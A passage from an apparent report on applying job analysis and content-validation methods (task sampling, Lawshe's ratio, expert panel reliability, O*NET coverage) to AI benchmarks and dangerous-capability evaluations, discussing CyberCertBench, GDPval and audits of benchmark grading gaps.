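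Next, the Navy surveyed 1,042 radio operators and supervisors, and 53% sent back usable answers. The operators rated how often they did each task and how complicated it was. The supervisors rated its importance for the mission and how often people got it wrong. Researchers used the ratings to pick the most critical tasks across the four areas, and experts then replaced four of these with tasks they found more appropriate. The final test had 15 tasks by this account, although the National Academies chapter and a later analysis of the same test both use a figure of 22.

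The services also dropped tasks that would have been too slow, costly or dangerous to test. The Marine Corps calculated that testing one area of infantry work would take 368 minutes, two-thirds of them spent digging a hole. The Army had infantrymen load, clear and maintain their weapons but not fire them, and only the Marine Corps kept a live-fire task. The Navy and the Air Force let mechanics explain some jet engine repairs aloud, because a mistake on a real engine would have cost too much.

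Some of these cuts do little harm. A mechanic who wires down one screw properly doesn't need to do it another 20 times. But the National Research Council objects to a grenade launcher test that covers everything except whether the soldier can hit a target. It wants testers to document such omissions and warn people who use the scores. The problem is worse in dangerous capability evaluations, where the tasks too dangerous to test are often the ones evaluators most want to know about.

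### Random or hand-picked tasks

Suppose a radio operator passes 12 of the 15 tasks. If the Navy had drawn those tasks at random from the 124, the best estimate would be that the operator could pass 80% of the whole list, or about 99 tasks. The standard error of that estimate is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.8 × 0.2/15) ≈ 0.10,

where p is the proportion passed and n is the number of tasks. If the Navy drew many different sets of 15 tasks for the same operator, the proportion passed would typically vary by about ten percentage points from one set to another.

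Two standard errors on either side give a rough 95% range of 60% to 100%, but this approximation is poor for so few tasks. The Wilson interval is more reliable and gives about 55% to 93%, which is still a wide range for six to eight hours of testing. Halving the standard error would take about four times as many tasks.

The formula covers only the variation between random draws. Suppose half of a job's tasks are easy to test, and a worker can do 80% of those but only 30% of the others, or 55% overall. A test of 15 easy-to-test tasks would give a score of around 80%, with an apparent standard error of 0.10. Using 60 of them would cut the apparent error to 0.05, but the score would still be about 25 points too high.

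Tasks in a random sample can have different chances of selection. The National Research Council asks only that each chance be known and greater than zero. For example, a tester can draw important tasks twice as often as the rest, then give each of them half the weight when estimating performance on the whole job. But reweighting can't make up for a task that had no chance of selection, such as firing live ammunition.

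Most of the military researchers still preferred to pick tasks by judgement. They argued that with so few places on the test, a random draw might miss the core of the job. They also worried that policymakers would reject a test that didn't look like the job, while Congress was following the project closely. Finally, judgement let them choose moderately difficult tasks, on which scores vary more between people, making it easier to find a correlation with the ASVAB. That variation is useful for ranking recruits, but it doesn't help measure how much of the job a recruit can do.

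Supporters of random sampling replied that experts tend to choose the tasks they have supervised most recently, or those that fit their own idea of the job. Panels in the Army and the Navy had disagreed substantially about which tasks were critical. The National Research Council's committee preferred to divide the job into content areas and draw tasks at random from each, so experts would still help define the areas.

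The Marine Corps did something close to this for its infantry test. It had about four hours to cover 13 areas of work and gave each area between 10 and 30 minutes, depending on its importance. It then drew subtasks at random within each area, giving those that involved more kinds of action a higher chance of selection. But it had already removed most of the hazardous and expensive subtasks, so the results applied only to the rest.

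The committee also checked how far the Navy's selection differed from a random one, using the version with 22 tasks. On average, 36% of radio operators had performed a given task from the full list, compared with 60% for a task on the test. That gap is about five standard errors, far more than chance would explain. Although the Navy had set out to find critical tasks, the test's tasks were only slightly more important than average. They were also slightly less complicated, but both differences were small enough to be due to chance.

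The tasks operators did more often also tended to be the ones they found less complicated, with a correlation of −0.65 between frequency and complexity across the full list. A test that favours common tasks can therefore make people look more capable than they are. An evaluator who asks security experts to name typical attack tasks may run into the same problem.

As a compromise, the committee suggested having a computer draw many random sets of tasks and discard any that differed too much from the full list in importance, frequency or difficulty. Experts could then reject up to, say, 10% of the remaining sets, and a final random draw would choose the test. The exact margin of error would be harder to work out, but the experts could no longer steer the test towards their favourite tasks. AI evaluators could do this with little effort if they had a rated list of tasks to draw from.

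### Giving a certification exam to a model

*CyberCertBench* (Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested language models on four sets of multiple-choice questions from cybersecurity certification exams, 437 questions in total. For comparison with people, it used 80%, a typical pass mark for such exams.

| Question set | Questions | Subject | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | 200 | General networking and security | Top models passed |
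| Fortinet ICS/SCADA | 43 | Concepts in industrial security | Many top models passed |
| ISA/IEC 62443 | 53 | A formal standard for industrial security | One model passed, with 81% |
| Fortinet NSE | 141 | Setting up and managing one company's products | No model passed; the best scored 62.4% |

Each model saw five example questions before the one it had to answer, and an answer counted only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones. Keppler and colleagues conclude that the best models know general security as well as a human expert but lack specialised knowledge, probably because their training data contained few proprietary manuals and formal standards. The newest models they tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, date from 2025, so current models may well do better.

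Calling 80% "human expert" performance is generous, since it is the minimum for a certificate, and no people answered these questions. Some results are also fragile because the question sets are small. A score of 81% on 53 questions means 43 correct answers, and the model would have failed with 42.

The selection of questions is a more serious weakness. Keppler and colleagues took them from websites where people share exam questions, and acknowledge that users tend to post questions they find difficult, surprising or likely to come up. They also excluded drag-and-drop questions and questions with images, and note that the sets contain too few scenarios and practical configuration tasks. They did not use the certification bodies' blueprints to select questions. This is a convenience sample, so the standard error formula doesn't show how a model would do on the official exam, let alone in the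 job.

They also made a harder version by removing every question that at least two of three small models had answered correctly. This removed about half of the questions, including 29 of the 43 on industrial security concepts. The harder version is better at separating strong models from weak ones, but it no longer has the same mix of content. Selecting questions this way resembles the military researchers' preference for tasks on which people's performance varies. A certification body would want to keep an easy question if it covered something every practitioner has to know.

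Even the official exam, with its blueprint, might be a poor measure of what a model can do. For a nurse, the exam is only one check among several. About nine in ten of the nurses in NCSBN's survey had a US associate or bachelor's degree in nursing, and 97.9% had some formal orientation in their new job. More than half worked with an assigned mentor, for ten weeks on average. The exam can leave out a lot because a nurse's teachers and supervisors see the rest, but a model that passes has not been through this training and supervision.

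Exam designers also leave out tasks that would show little about a person. The military services, for example, dropped tasks that experts judged trivial, because testing them would have taken time and revealed little about job performance. Such tasks might be more informative for a model, which may fail at the trivial parts of a job even if it can answer the hard questions. The NCLEX could also misestimate a model's ability, because its scoring depends on how hard each question was for human candidates, and different questions may be hard for a model.

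The model may also have seen the questions before. NCSBN tracks which questions each candidate has had and doesn't give them to that candidate again. The CyberCertBench questions were on public websites, often with answers, so they may well have been in the models' training data.

All of this makes a pass less convincing for a model than for a person. A fail isn't very reassuring either, because the models had to answer the Fortinet questions from memory, while someone planning an attack could give the model the manual.

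## How expert panels judge whether a test covers its subject

A certification body usually asks a panel of subject-matter experts to check that its test questions match its blueprint. AI evaluators can do the same, and for dangerous capabilities they may have few other ways to check a test, because they can't compare test scores with real attacks.

Panels judge the two qualities that Messick wanted in a test's tasks. Sproule (2009), in *Rationale and Research Evidence Supporting the Use of Content Validation*, calls them relevance and representativeness, and takes the second to mean that the items cover the parts of the domain in the right proportions. (Psychologists dispute whether evidence of this kind counts as validity at all.)

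To judge relevance, each expert rates each item, for example as essential or not. To check items against the blueprint, the experts can sort them into its categories without knowing which category the writer intended. *Job analysis ratings and criterion-related validity* (Weekley, Labrador and colleagues, 2019) describes a personality questionnaire whose development began with this kind of sorting. Six experts independently sorted 524 draft questions into 17 traits, and the developers dropped every question on which fewer than half of the experts agreed, leaving 370.

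Finding what the test leaves out is harder. The experts have to compare the whole test with a list of the domain's parts or, if there is no list, think of the gaps themselves.

### Lawshe's content validity ratio

In 1975 the psychologist Charles Lawshe proposed a simple way to turn experts' votes into a number. Each panellist calls an item "essential", "useful, but not essential" or "not necessary". If n of the N panellists call it essential, its content validity ratio is

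(n − N/2)/(N/2).

The ratio is −1 if nobody calls the item essential, 0 if half the panel does and 1 if everyone does. Researchers have used it to develop a wide range of measures, including a checklist for intubating patients and a survey about airport check-in kiosks.

On a panel of ten, eight "essential" votes give a ratio of (8 − 5)/5 = 0.6 and nine give (9 − 5)/5 = 0.8. To decide whether to keep an item, Lawshe compared its ratio with a critical value, the lowest ratio that a panel voting by coin toss would reach no more than 5% of the time. Lawshe's table, which his colleague Lowell Schipper calculated, gives 0.62 for a panel of ten, so an item needs at least nine votes.

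Neither man published the method behind the table, and both had died by the time Wilson, Pan and Schumsky tried to reconstruct it in *Recalculation of the Critical Values for Lawshe's Content Validity Ratio* (2012). They suspected an error because the critical value rises from 0.75 for eight panellists to 0.78 for nine, while elsewhere in the table it falls or stays the same as panels get larger. Their new table gives 0.52 for a panel of ten, so an item would pass with eight votes.

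Ayre and Scally (2014) argue in *Critical values for Lawshe's content validity ratio* that this correction was a mistake. The rise that looked like an error is real, because votes come in whole numbers. A panel of eight needs at least seven votes (0.75), and a panel of nine needs at least eight (0.78). Wilson and colleagues had approximated the votes with a smooth curve and left out the usual adjustment for whole numbers, so their critical values were too low. Ayre and Scally calculated the probabilities exactly and got 0.80 for a panel of ten, which again means nine votes.

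| "Essential" votes out of ten | Content validity ratio | Chance of at least this many from coin tosses | Lawshe (0.62) | Wilson and colleagues (0.52) | Ayre and Scally (0.80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.4 | 17.2% | Drop | Drop | Drop |
| 8 | 0.6 | 5.5% | Drop | Keep | Drop |
| 9 | 0.8 | 1.1% | Keep | Keep | Keep |

The 2012 values are still in use. Alqahtani (2026), in *contentValidity*, a software package for calculating these statistics, offers them as the "corrected" ones.

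The coin-toss comparison is a bigger problem than the difference between eight and nine votes. Panellists choose among three answers, so if they picked at random, they would call an item essential only a third of the time. On that assumption, seven votes out of ten would be enough. Agreement above chance is also weak evidence that an item is essential, since experts who share a mistaken belief will easily reach it too.

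The rule is also very strict for small panels. With five to seven members, an item needs a unanimous vote to be kept. With four or fewer, even a unanimous vote doesn't reach the 5% level, because four coins all come up heads 6.25% of the time. A panel of three, like the chemistry experts behind Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5.1, could not pass Lawshe's test even if all its members agreed.

### The content validity index

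Lawshe's content validity index rates the whole test by averaging the ratios of the items that the test's makers keep. Suppose ten panellists review five items, which get 10, 9, 9, 8 and 5 "essential" votes. Their ratios are 1.0, 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 and 0. Only the first three meet Ayre and Scally's critical value, so the makers keep those, and the index is (1.0 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.87.

The average over all five items would have been 0.64, so the index went up because the test got shorter. With only the first item left, it would be 1.0. A driving test that covered only parking could also get 1.0 if every examiner agreed that parking is essential. The index measures how relevant the remaining items are, but it can't show that a topic is missing.

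Nursing researchers use the same name for a different figure, the share of experts who give an item one of the top two ratings on a four-point scale of relevance. If eight of ten experts do so, the item's index is 0.8, whereas eight "essential" votes out of ten give a Lawshe ratio of 0.6. "Relevant" is also an easier standard than "essential". Readers who see an index of 0.8 therefore need to know which version the test's makers used.

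### Why agreement is not accuracy

Experts can agree for reasons that have nothing to do with the job. Morgeson and Campion, in *A Framework of Sources of Inaccuracy in Job Analysis*, list 16 ways job analysis can go wrong, and some of them make agreement look like better evidence than it is. Junior members of a committee may go along with senior ones, especially if the decision must be unanimous. Groups also tend to discuss what everyone already knows, so a fact that only one member knows may never come up. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a worker who knows that management likes the word "teamwork" agrees that teamwork is important, although she has seen no increase in it in her job.

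Morgeson and Campion interviewed 26 job analysis experts about an early version of their list of errors, and the experts recognised nearly all of them. That is reasonable evidence that the errors happen, but it doesn't show how often they do.

Researchers have measured agreement much more often than accuracy. *A Meta-Analysis of Job Analysis Reliability* (Dierdorff and Wilson, 2003) combined 299 reliability estimates from 46 studies. The average reliability between raters, where 1 means perfect consistency, was 0.77 for specific tasks and 0.61 for general work activities. Ratings of how difficult tasks are, which matter to evaluators who want to know where an attacker would get stuck, were less reliable on average than ratings of their importance (0.63 against 0.77).

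Many of these studies had far more raters than a typical panel has members, and averaging over more raters makes a result more reliable. If r is the reliability of a single rater, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters as

kr/(1 + (k − 1)r).

For example, if r is 0.2, averaging five raters gives a reliability of 0.56, and averaging 25 gives 0.86. When Dierdorff and Wilson used this formula to adjust every estimate to five raters and 100 items, average reliability for tasks fell to 0.31. With 25 raters, it was 0.57. Two panels of five could therefore rank the same tasks quite differently, even if each was satisfied with its ranking.

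Results also varied by type of rater. After adjustment to five raters and 100 items, the figure for tasks was 0.76 for professional job analysts, 0.49 for supervisors and other senior experts, and 0.39 for people doing the job. These differences are uncertain because there were only about ten estimates each for the analysts and the senior experts.

### Checking ratings against job performance

To measure a panel's accuracy, researchers need something outside the panel to compare its ratings with. Weekley and colleagues used job performance. In 48 studies, 1,533 workers and supervisors rated how important personality traits were for a job. Separately, 12,210 employees took a personality test, and their supervisors rated their work. If the first group's ratings were accurate, the traits they rated as important should have best predicted performance.

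| Job family | Traits compared | Correlation between rated importance and predictive power |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | 16 | 0.56 |
| Retail associates | 20 | 0.49 |
| Retail managers | 21 | 0.50 |
| Sales professionals | 18 | −0.02 |

The average correlation was 0.38, which suggests that experts often know something about what a job requires. But the sample size for each correlation is the number of traits, so the estimates are imprecise. For retail associates, the 95% range is roughly 0.06 to 0.77.

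The ratings failed completely for sales professionals. Raters gave initiative and independence the same average importance, 4.26 out of 5, but initiative correlated with performance at 0.26, more than any other trait, and independence at −0.08. Weekley and colleagues suspect they grouped too many different jobs together. Some salespeople look for new customers while others sell more to existing ones, and averaging the ratings hides this difference.

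They also cite two older studies that tested Lawshe's ratio itself and got worse results. One looked at an exercise in which candidates work through a pile of office paperwork, and found no relationship between a skill's ratio and how well that skill predicted performance. The other looked at interview questions in three groups and found a positive relationship in only one group.

All of this evidence concerns traits, skills and interview questions in ordinary jobs. Weekley and colleagues think knowledge and skills may be easier to rate than personality, but no comparable check exists for the steps of an attack.

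### How the choice of experts shapes the domain

Suppose a panel has nine specialists in breaking into networks and one in deceiving staff, and each rates only items from their own field as essential. Every network item would be kept, with nine votes out of ten, and every deception item would be dropped, with only one. The content validity index would be 0.8 even though the test left out a whole type of attack.

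Licensing bodies try to prevent this by choosing people who resemble the profession. *Informational Series No. 1* (2020), a guide to occupational analysis for licensing exams, recommends a sample that matches the profession's mix of regions, ethnicity, gender, experience and specialties. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities can't do this so easily, because nobody knows the mix of people who might carry out an attack. Some attacks, including most biological ones, have no workforce to sample from.

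The evidence that specialists overrate their own field is mostly indirect. Weekley and colleagues describe a 2004 study by Morgeson, Campion and others in which workers exaggerated the abilities their own jobs required, while supervisors and job analysts did not show the same pattern. In Weekley and colleagues' own data, supervisors' importance ratings predicted trait validity somewhat better than workers' ratings (an average correlation of 0.43 against 0.29), though the order was reversed among retail managers. Workers have reasons, such as pay, to make their jobs look demanding, and security researchers on an AI panel may have similar reasons to make their specialty look important.

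Another worry is that experts forget what beginners find hard. Weekley and colleagues found that more experienced workers were, on average, no more accurate in rating their jobs than newer ones, contrary to what the researchers had expected. The more experienced workers did worse among customer service representatives (0.22 against 0.45) and better among retail managers (0.54 against 0.35). Weekley and colleagues suggest that less experienced people may be better judges of what someone needs on the first day. If so, a panel of only senior scientists would be a poor choice to judge a test of whether a model helps novices, because they might leave out steps they no longer notice but that would stop a beginner.

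Panels also tend to leave out tasks when they write the task list themselves. *A Comparison of Subject Matter Experts' Perceptions and Job Analysis Surveys* finds that, in three credentialing programmes, lists based only on experts' judgement were generally narrower than lists based on surveys of the profession. The experts' judgements also often matched the surveys less closely on procedures than on other tasks. Some earlier comparisons found that small panels and large surveys gave similar ratings, so experts may be better at rating a list than at writing one. An item-by-item review can't repair a narrow list, because the panel reviews only the items already on it.

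### What can improve a panel's judgement

The most direct way to catch missing topics is to ask experts about coverage separately. Wilson and colleagues describe a review in which experts judge each item and then whether the items adequately cover every aspect of each part of the domain. A survey of people outside the panel can show whether the list of parts is too narrow. If experts write down their ratings before discussing them, senior members are less likely to sway the others.

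It also helps to ask about specific behaviours. *Call Me Old Fashioned*, a thesis on the accuracy of job analysis, found that ratings of separate behaviours came closer to an outside analysis of the job than overall ratings did. Morgeson and Campion cite several other studies in which detailed judgements were more reliable and accurate. But detailed surveys are longer, and people get careless when they have to rate hundreds of items.

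Weekley and colleagues recommend including plenty of supervisors and perhaps leaving out anyone who doesn't claim to know the job extremely well. Raters who claimed to know it that well had an average correlation of 0.40, compared with 0.22 for the rest. Removing extreme ratings, another common practice, made no difference.

They also suggest asking experts which requirements separate good performers from poor ones, rather than which are important. In their experience, experts rated numerical reasoning important for accountants but said it did little to distinguish good accountants from weak ones, because nearly everyone hired was good at it. The equivalent for a dangerous capability test would be to ask which steps stop people who attempt the whole task.

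Averaging a split vote may discard useful information. If five experts on a panel of ten know one route to a goal and five know another, the key step on each route gets five votes and a ratio of 0. Lawshe's method would drop both steps and keep only those that the two routes share. The test could then miss a model that can help with either route, unless the test's makers check which experts voted for which steps.

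## AI benchmarks built from, or checked against, occupational tasks

Most attempts to apply job analysis to AI concern ordinary work, because governments and companies want to know which jobs AI could do. Some researchers have asked experts to judge AI's ability to do a job's tasks. Others have built a benchmark from the tasks, or compared existing benchmarks with a list of them. None of this work was designed to measure danger, but evaluators of dangerous capabilities would face many of the same problems.

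### The OECD's expert ratings

In 2021 the OECD was looking for a way to compare AI with human workers. Dorsey and Oppler, of the Human Resources Research Organization, proposed starting from an occupational taxonomy such as O*NET and having experts judge whether AI could meet each job's requirements. A typical certification exam has about 160 questions, so judging AI on one exam for each of nearly 1,000 occupations would take about 160,000 judgements. They suggested choosing one occupation with an available exam from each of O*NET's 23 job families, which would take 3,680 judgements, or from each of its 16 career clusters, which would take 2,560.

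Teams of computer scientists, occupational psychologists and people who do the job would judge AI on exam questions and O*NET tasks, as well as on broader activities and general abilities. A judgement about a specific task is easier to ground in real work, but it provides little information about other occupations. If the general and specific judgements led to the same conclusions, the OECD could apply the general ones to occupations outside the sample. Otherwise, it would have to collect specific judgements for every occupation it cared about.

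Dorsey and Oppler wrote that agreement alone would not make the judgements valid, and that someone would also have to compare them with what AI systems do in each occupation, which could be expensive where nobody yet uses AI. A single occupation is also a small sample of a job family. For example, penetration testers and web developers are in the same family, but AI could be much better at one job than the other.

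*Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests* (Kalamova) describes a much smaller trial by the OECD. In July 2022, 12 computer scientists rated AI on 13 tasks from German and US exams for six occupations, including cosmetologist and technical product designer. They used a five-point scale from 0% ("No, AI cannot do it") to 100% ("Yes, AI can do it"), or said they did not know. Occupational psychologists joined the discussion afterwards. Average confidence ranged from 10% to 92% across tasks.

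The OECD counted ratings of 75% and 100% as yes, and 0% and 25% as no. It reported a consensus when at least seven of the 12 experts were on the same side, which happened for nine of the 13 tasks (four yes and five no). That is a low threshold, because experts who picked one of the five ratings at random would have reached it on about four tasks. Lawshe's rule would require ten votes out of 12. The experts also differed in their general optimism. Their average ratings across the tasks ranged from 30% to 73%, although ten of the 12 averages were between 40% and 60%.

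Much of the disagreement came from the task descriptions. One task asked for a computer model of a part without saying what the part was, and some experts searched the internet for the missing context. Most tasks with short descriptions got higher ratings than those with long ones. The experts gave AI a 35% chance of doing a manicure, which had a short description, and a 19% chance of chemically waving hair, which had a detailed one. Kalamova notes that the short descriptions may have left out difficulties, but that those tasks may also have been easier.

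The experts also had to guess at conditions the survey did not specify. Some pictured a general-purpose system and others a machine built for the task, and they made different assumptions about how predictable the workplace would be. Some also knew little about the occupations.

In September 2022 the OECD tried again with nine of the tasks. It added videos and a revised job analysis, and asked the experts to rate underlying capabilities, such as sensory perception, instead of whole tasks. For each capability, they rated what AI could do and what the job required of a person. The experts found the capability categories vague and the three-level scale confusing, and some did not know whether to rate AI's general ability or its ability in that task. Many answered "don't know". The OECD then decided to look for other uses for the occupational tasks.

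These ratings also became outdated quickly. ChatGPT came out within months, and the experts said in later meetings that it could do some of the language and reasoning work they had considered difficult for AI.

Experts who judge whether a model could help with a step in an attack would face the same difficulties. The answer depends on the attacker's skills, tools and target, which a one-line task statement doesn't specify. Experts who make different assumptions about these may give different answers even if they agree about what the model can do.

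### GDPval

OpenAI avoided the need for such forecasts by having models do the work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. The occupations come from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From each sector, OpenAI chose up to five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. GPT-4o, a language model, labeled every O*NET task as digital or not. An occupation counted as mostly digital if its digital tasks had at least 60% of the total weight, calculated from O*NET's ratings of relevance, importance and frequency.

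GDPval's 44 occupations include lawyers, registered nurses and software developers, but no computer security or laboratory jobs. Penetration testers were ineligible regardless of their earnings, because they fall under a catch-all group in the US wage statistics, "Computer Occupations, All Other", and GDPval leaves out all such groups.

People from each occupation wrote the tasks. They needed at least four years' experience and had 14 on average, and OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. A task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a product such as a report or spreadsheet. Tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. The writers matched their requests to O*NET's task statements for their occupation, and other experts reviewed each task at least three times. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, five per occupation.

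Other experts in the same occupation graded the models on those 220 tasks by comparing a model's product with a human professional's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour. Pairs of graders had an agreement score of 71%, where chance would give 50%, so a single grade is not very reliable. OpenAI also trained an automated grader, whose agreement score with the human experts was 66%.

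The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, produced work that the graders rated as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. Each request explained the task in detail, which gave the models an advantage that many workers lack. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find data, GPT-5 did worse.

The 47.6% figure dates from 2025, and models have improved a lot since then. GDPval has also become less prominent. OpenAI gave no GDPval score for its model GPT-6 Astra, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026). In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, dropped its version of GDPval from its main index.

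*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on a newer set of professional tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. These tasks differ from GDPval's, so the result can't be used to update the 47.6% figure.

Patwardhan and colleagues also compared their 220 public tasks with three of O*NET's lists:

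| O*NET list | Entries | Entries the tasks touch | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | 35 | 25 | 71.4% |
| Generalized work activities | 41 | 26 | 63.4% |
| Task statements | 1,470 | 208 | 14.1% |

The same set of tasks therefore covers either most of the work or about a seventh of it, depending on which list it is compared with. An average occupation has about 33 task statements, and the five public tasks touch fewer than five of them. The full benchmark has six times as many tasks and probably touches more of the statements.

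GDPval's gaps are also systematic. It leaves out physical work and any task that requires a lot of tacit knowledge, proprietary software, personal data or communication with other people. These limits are reasonable for a first version, and the paper lists them openly. But a test of dangerous capabilities with the same limits would leave out hands-on lab work in biology and deceiving staff in a cyberattack.

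### Comparing 43 benchmarks with O*NET

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) studied 43 existing benchmarks for AI agents, with 72,342 tasks in total. They included only benchmarks in which an agent acts in an interactive environment, such as a web browser, and at least some tasks resemble real work.

They arranged O*NET's contents into two trees. The domain tree divides work into 23 job families, then into occupations and their tasks. The skill tree divides what O*NET calls work activities into four broad groups, then nine smaller ones, then 41 activities. A path runs from the top of a tree to one of its most specific entries.

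GPT-5 read each task's instructions along with the trees, and listed every path the task involved. Since many benchmarks contain thousands of similar tasks, Wang and colleagues drew tasks from the large ones in batches of five until new batches added little coverage. GPT-5 therefore labelled 10,288 tasks, about a seventh of the total. They defined coverage as

number of different paths that the tasks touch / number of paths in the tree.

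Together, the 43 benchmarks covered 56.5% of the domain tree and 85.4% of the skill tree. According to Wang and colleagues, skill coverage was higher because one task can involve several general activities, such as finding information and analysing it, while belonging to a narrow occupation.

The two percentages equal 13 of the 23 job families and 35 of the 41 activities, so coverage seems to have been counted at those levels. Counting occupations or individual tasks would probably have given much lower coverage, as it did for GDPval. The level may also vary between benchmarks, since the skill figures for three of them (22.2%, 33.3% and 44.4%) match fractions of the nine smaller groups but not of the 41 activities.

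Wang and colleagues report that GDPval's public tasks cover 24 of the 41 activities, a skill coverage of 58.5%. Patwardhan and colleagues had counted 26. The similar totals are mildly reassuring about the method, although the two teams may not have found the same activities.

Most of the tasks belong to the computer and mathematical family, which accounts for only 7.6% of US employment. Management work is 88% digital but makes up only 1.4% of the benchmark examples, and legal work is 70% digital but makes up 0.3%. "Getting Information" and "Working with Computers" dominate the activities tested, while interaction with other people is rare. Wang and colleagues think that benchmark designers prefer work that is easy to describe in writing and check automatically. Consistent with this, Bean and colleagues found that many benchmarks take at least some of their tasks from whatever is readily available.

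The benchmarks also contain few complex tasks outside a handful of fields. Wang and colleagues broke records of agents' work into steps and measured complexity by the number of steps. They defined an agent's autonomy as the highest complexity at which its success rate reached a chosen threshold, such as 80%. Apart from computing, business and office work, most domains had few or no tasks with more than six steps. The benchmarks therefore provide little evidence about how agents handle long tasks in those domains, even when the domains count as covered.

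The paper gives two accounts of how people checked a sample of GPT-5's labels. In the main text, two people checked 90 tasks, and agreement was 90.9% for domains and 89.3% for skills. In the appendix, three graduate students checked 20 tasks from each benchmark and agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of domain labels and 93% of skill labels. Both accounts suggest that the labels are mostly sensible. But according to the appendix, the students judged labels that GPT-5 had already written. They may have been more likely to accept a plausible label than to choose it themselves, and a missing label is harder to notice than a wrong one.

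### What a single touch hides

Under this formula, a path counts as covered if at least one task involves it, so legal work can count as covered even if it makes up only 0.3% of the examples. A benchmark with 999 programming tasks and one legal task has the same coverage as a benchmark with 500 of each. This makes sense for finding work that nobody tests, but it doesn't show whether a benchmark has enough tasks in each area to measure a model's ability there, or whether those tasks are important or difficult.

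Rare labelling errors can also raise coverage. Suppose GPT-5 wrongly assigned a particular job family to one task in 1,000. Among 10,288 tasks, that would produce about ten false touches, and a single one is enough for the family to count as covered. Errors can't have been that common for every family, since ten of the 23 had no touches, but some of the other 13 might count as covered only because of a few mistakes. The distribution of tasks, which Wang and colleagues also report, is much less sensitive to such errors, because ten wrong labels hardly change a family's share.

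Judging by their names and categories, none of the 43 benchmarks is an attack benchmark, though the list does include LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills, and a general benchmark such as TerminalBench may contain some security tasks. Penetration testers and information security analysts belong to the computer and mathematical job family, which has more tasks than any other. Coverage by job family alone could therefore make it seem that benchmarks test security work thoroughly, when most of the tasks in that family are ordinary programming.

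A finer taxonomy would only partly help with this. O*NET, for example, lists "Identify security system weaknesses, using penetration tests" as a single task statement. One easy exercise on a well-known flaw would be enough to count it as covered, even if the model had never been tested on an unfamiliar network.

### Work that is in the test but not in the score

Even a task that closely matches the job can reveal little if the grader looks at only part of the result. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) proposes a one-page record with four fields to show when this happens. Three fields come from research on how people organise work, and the fourth comes from Messick and Kane's validity theory. The paper's main example is a software task in which a model must write a script that uploads a file of users to cloud storage.

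| Field | What it records | The upload task |
|---|---|---|
| Represented activity | The kind of work the task stands for | Carrying out a procedure and keeping records |
| Tested setting | Materials, tools, the model's role and the starting point | The user file, login details and a simulated storage service |
| Required work product | What the next person or system needs | A working script and an uploaded file with the same rows as the original |
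| Evaluated result | What the grader checks | The script runs and puts a correctly formatted, non-empty file in the right place |

Nothing in the last row compares the uploaded users with the original ones. Hua and colleagues wrote three faulty scripts to see whether this mattered. One uploaded five made-up users, another uploaded only the first row of the original data, and the third scrambled all the email addresses. All three passed all six of the task's tests. When Hua and colleagues added one check that compared the rows, the faulty scripts failed and the correct script still passed.

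The upload task comes from APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark. Hua and colleagues then read the tests for all 25 public tasks in its Integration section, where models connect business and cloud services. In 12 tasks, the tests checked everything the main product should take from the source data against that data. In ten they checked only some of it, and in three they checked none. A model could therefore alter data in those 13 tasks and still pass. In one of them, a script passed all 14 tests even though it never contacted the ticketing system it was supposed to archive and uploaded a file containing only column headings.

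The checks were incomplete mostly for tasks that required larger outputs. Of the 13 tasks with incomplete checks, 11 required a collection of records, while ten of the 12 with complete checks required a single record or value. If this pattern holds elsewhere, longer and more realistic tasks could leave more of the work unscored unless designers also write more checks.

Two authors coded the tests independently and agreed on 21 of the 25 tasks (a kappa of 0.73). They then used their disagreements to clarify the definitions, and a third author agreed with the final codes on all 25. This full agreement is less impressive than it looks because the definitions had been clarified on the same tasks. The authors ran faulty scripts for only two tasks and judged the other 11 by reading the test code. The audit covers one section of one benchmark and shows what the tests would accept, not what models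 submitted, so models that passed may have copied the data correctly.

Still, the audit shows a weakness in any coverage figure based on task descriptions. GPT-5 labelled Wang and colleagues' tasks from the instructions alone, so it could count a benchmark as covering record-keeping because the instructions asked for accurate records, even if no test checked the records.

Hua and colleagues distinguish an evaluation gap from a scope boundary. An evaluation gap exists when the grader doesn't check something that the task materials or the benchmark's own claims require. A scope boundary exists when the unchecked requirement comes only from how the work would continue in a real workplace. It limits what anyone can conclude from the score but isn't a fault in the benchmark.

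One GDPval task has both a scope boundary and an evaluation gap. It asks for a tool to assess the risk of giving federal grants to applicants. In a real office, someone would sign off and archive the tool, but GDPval makes no claim about those steps, so leaving them out is a scope boundary. The task also requires the tool to work for all types of applicant, and the public scoring rubric doesn't check this, which is an evaluation gap. The experts who compared whole products could still have noticed if a tool didn't meet this requirement.

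Under this rule, a scope boundary can become an evaluation gap when a test is used to support a broader claim. A test of whether a model can find a software flaw doesn't need to cover the later steps of an attack. If a developer cites the same test as evidence that the model could not help anyone complete an attack, leaving out those steps is a gap, because the claim now covers them.

Incomplete scoring can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. The faulty upload scripts would have earned full marks although they were useless to the person who needed them. OfficeQA Pro, a benchmark of questions about US Treasury documents, scores only the final number, so a model can get full marks by recalling that number from its training data. A model that finds the right documents but makes an arithmetic slip at the end gets no marks. An attacker could probably correct a small slip, so a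 model that scores zero for this reason could still provide substantial help.

Hua and colleagues also wrote a list of activities for the first field of their record. They took 12,464 O*NET task statements from occupations that need at least moderate preparation, after removing statements mainly about physical labour, performance or routine clerical work. A clustering program sorted 8,372 of these into 108 groups, which the researchers merged into 18 activities, such as analysis, troubleshooting and teaching. They then applied the 18 labels to all 12,464 statements.

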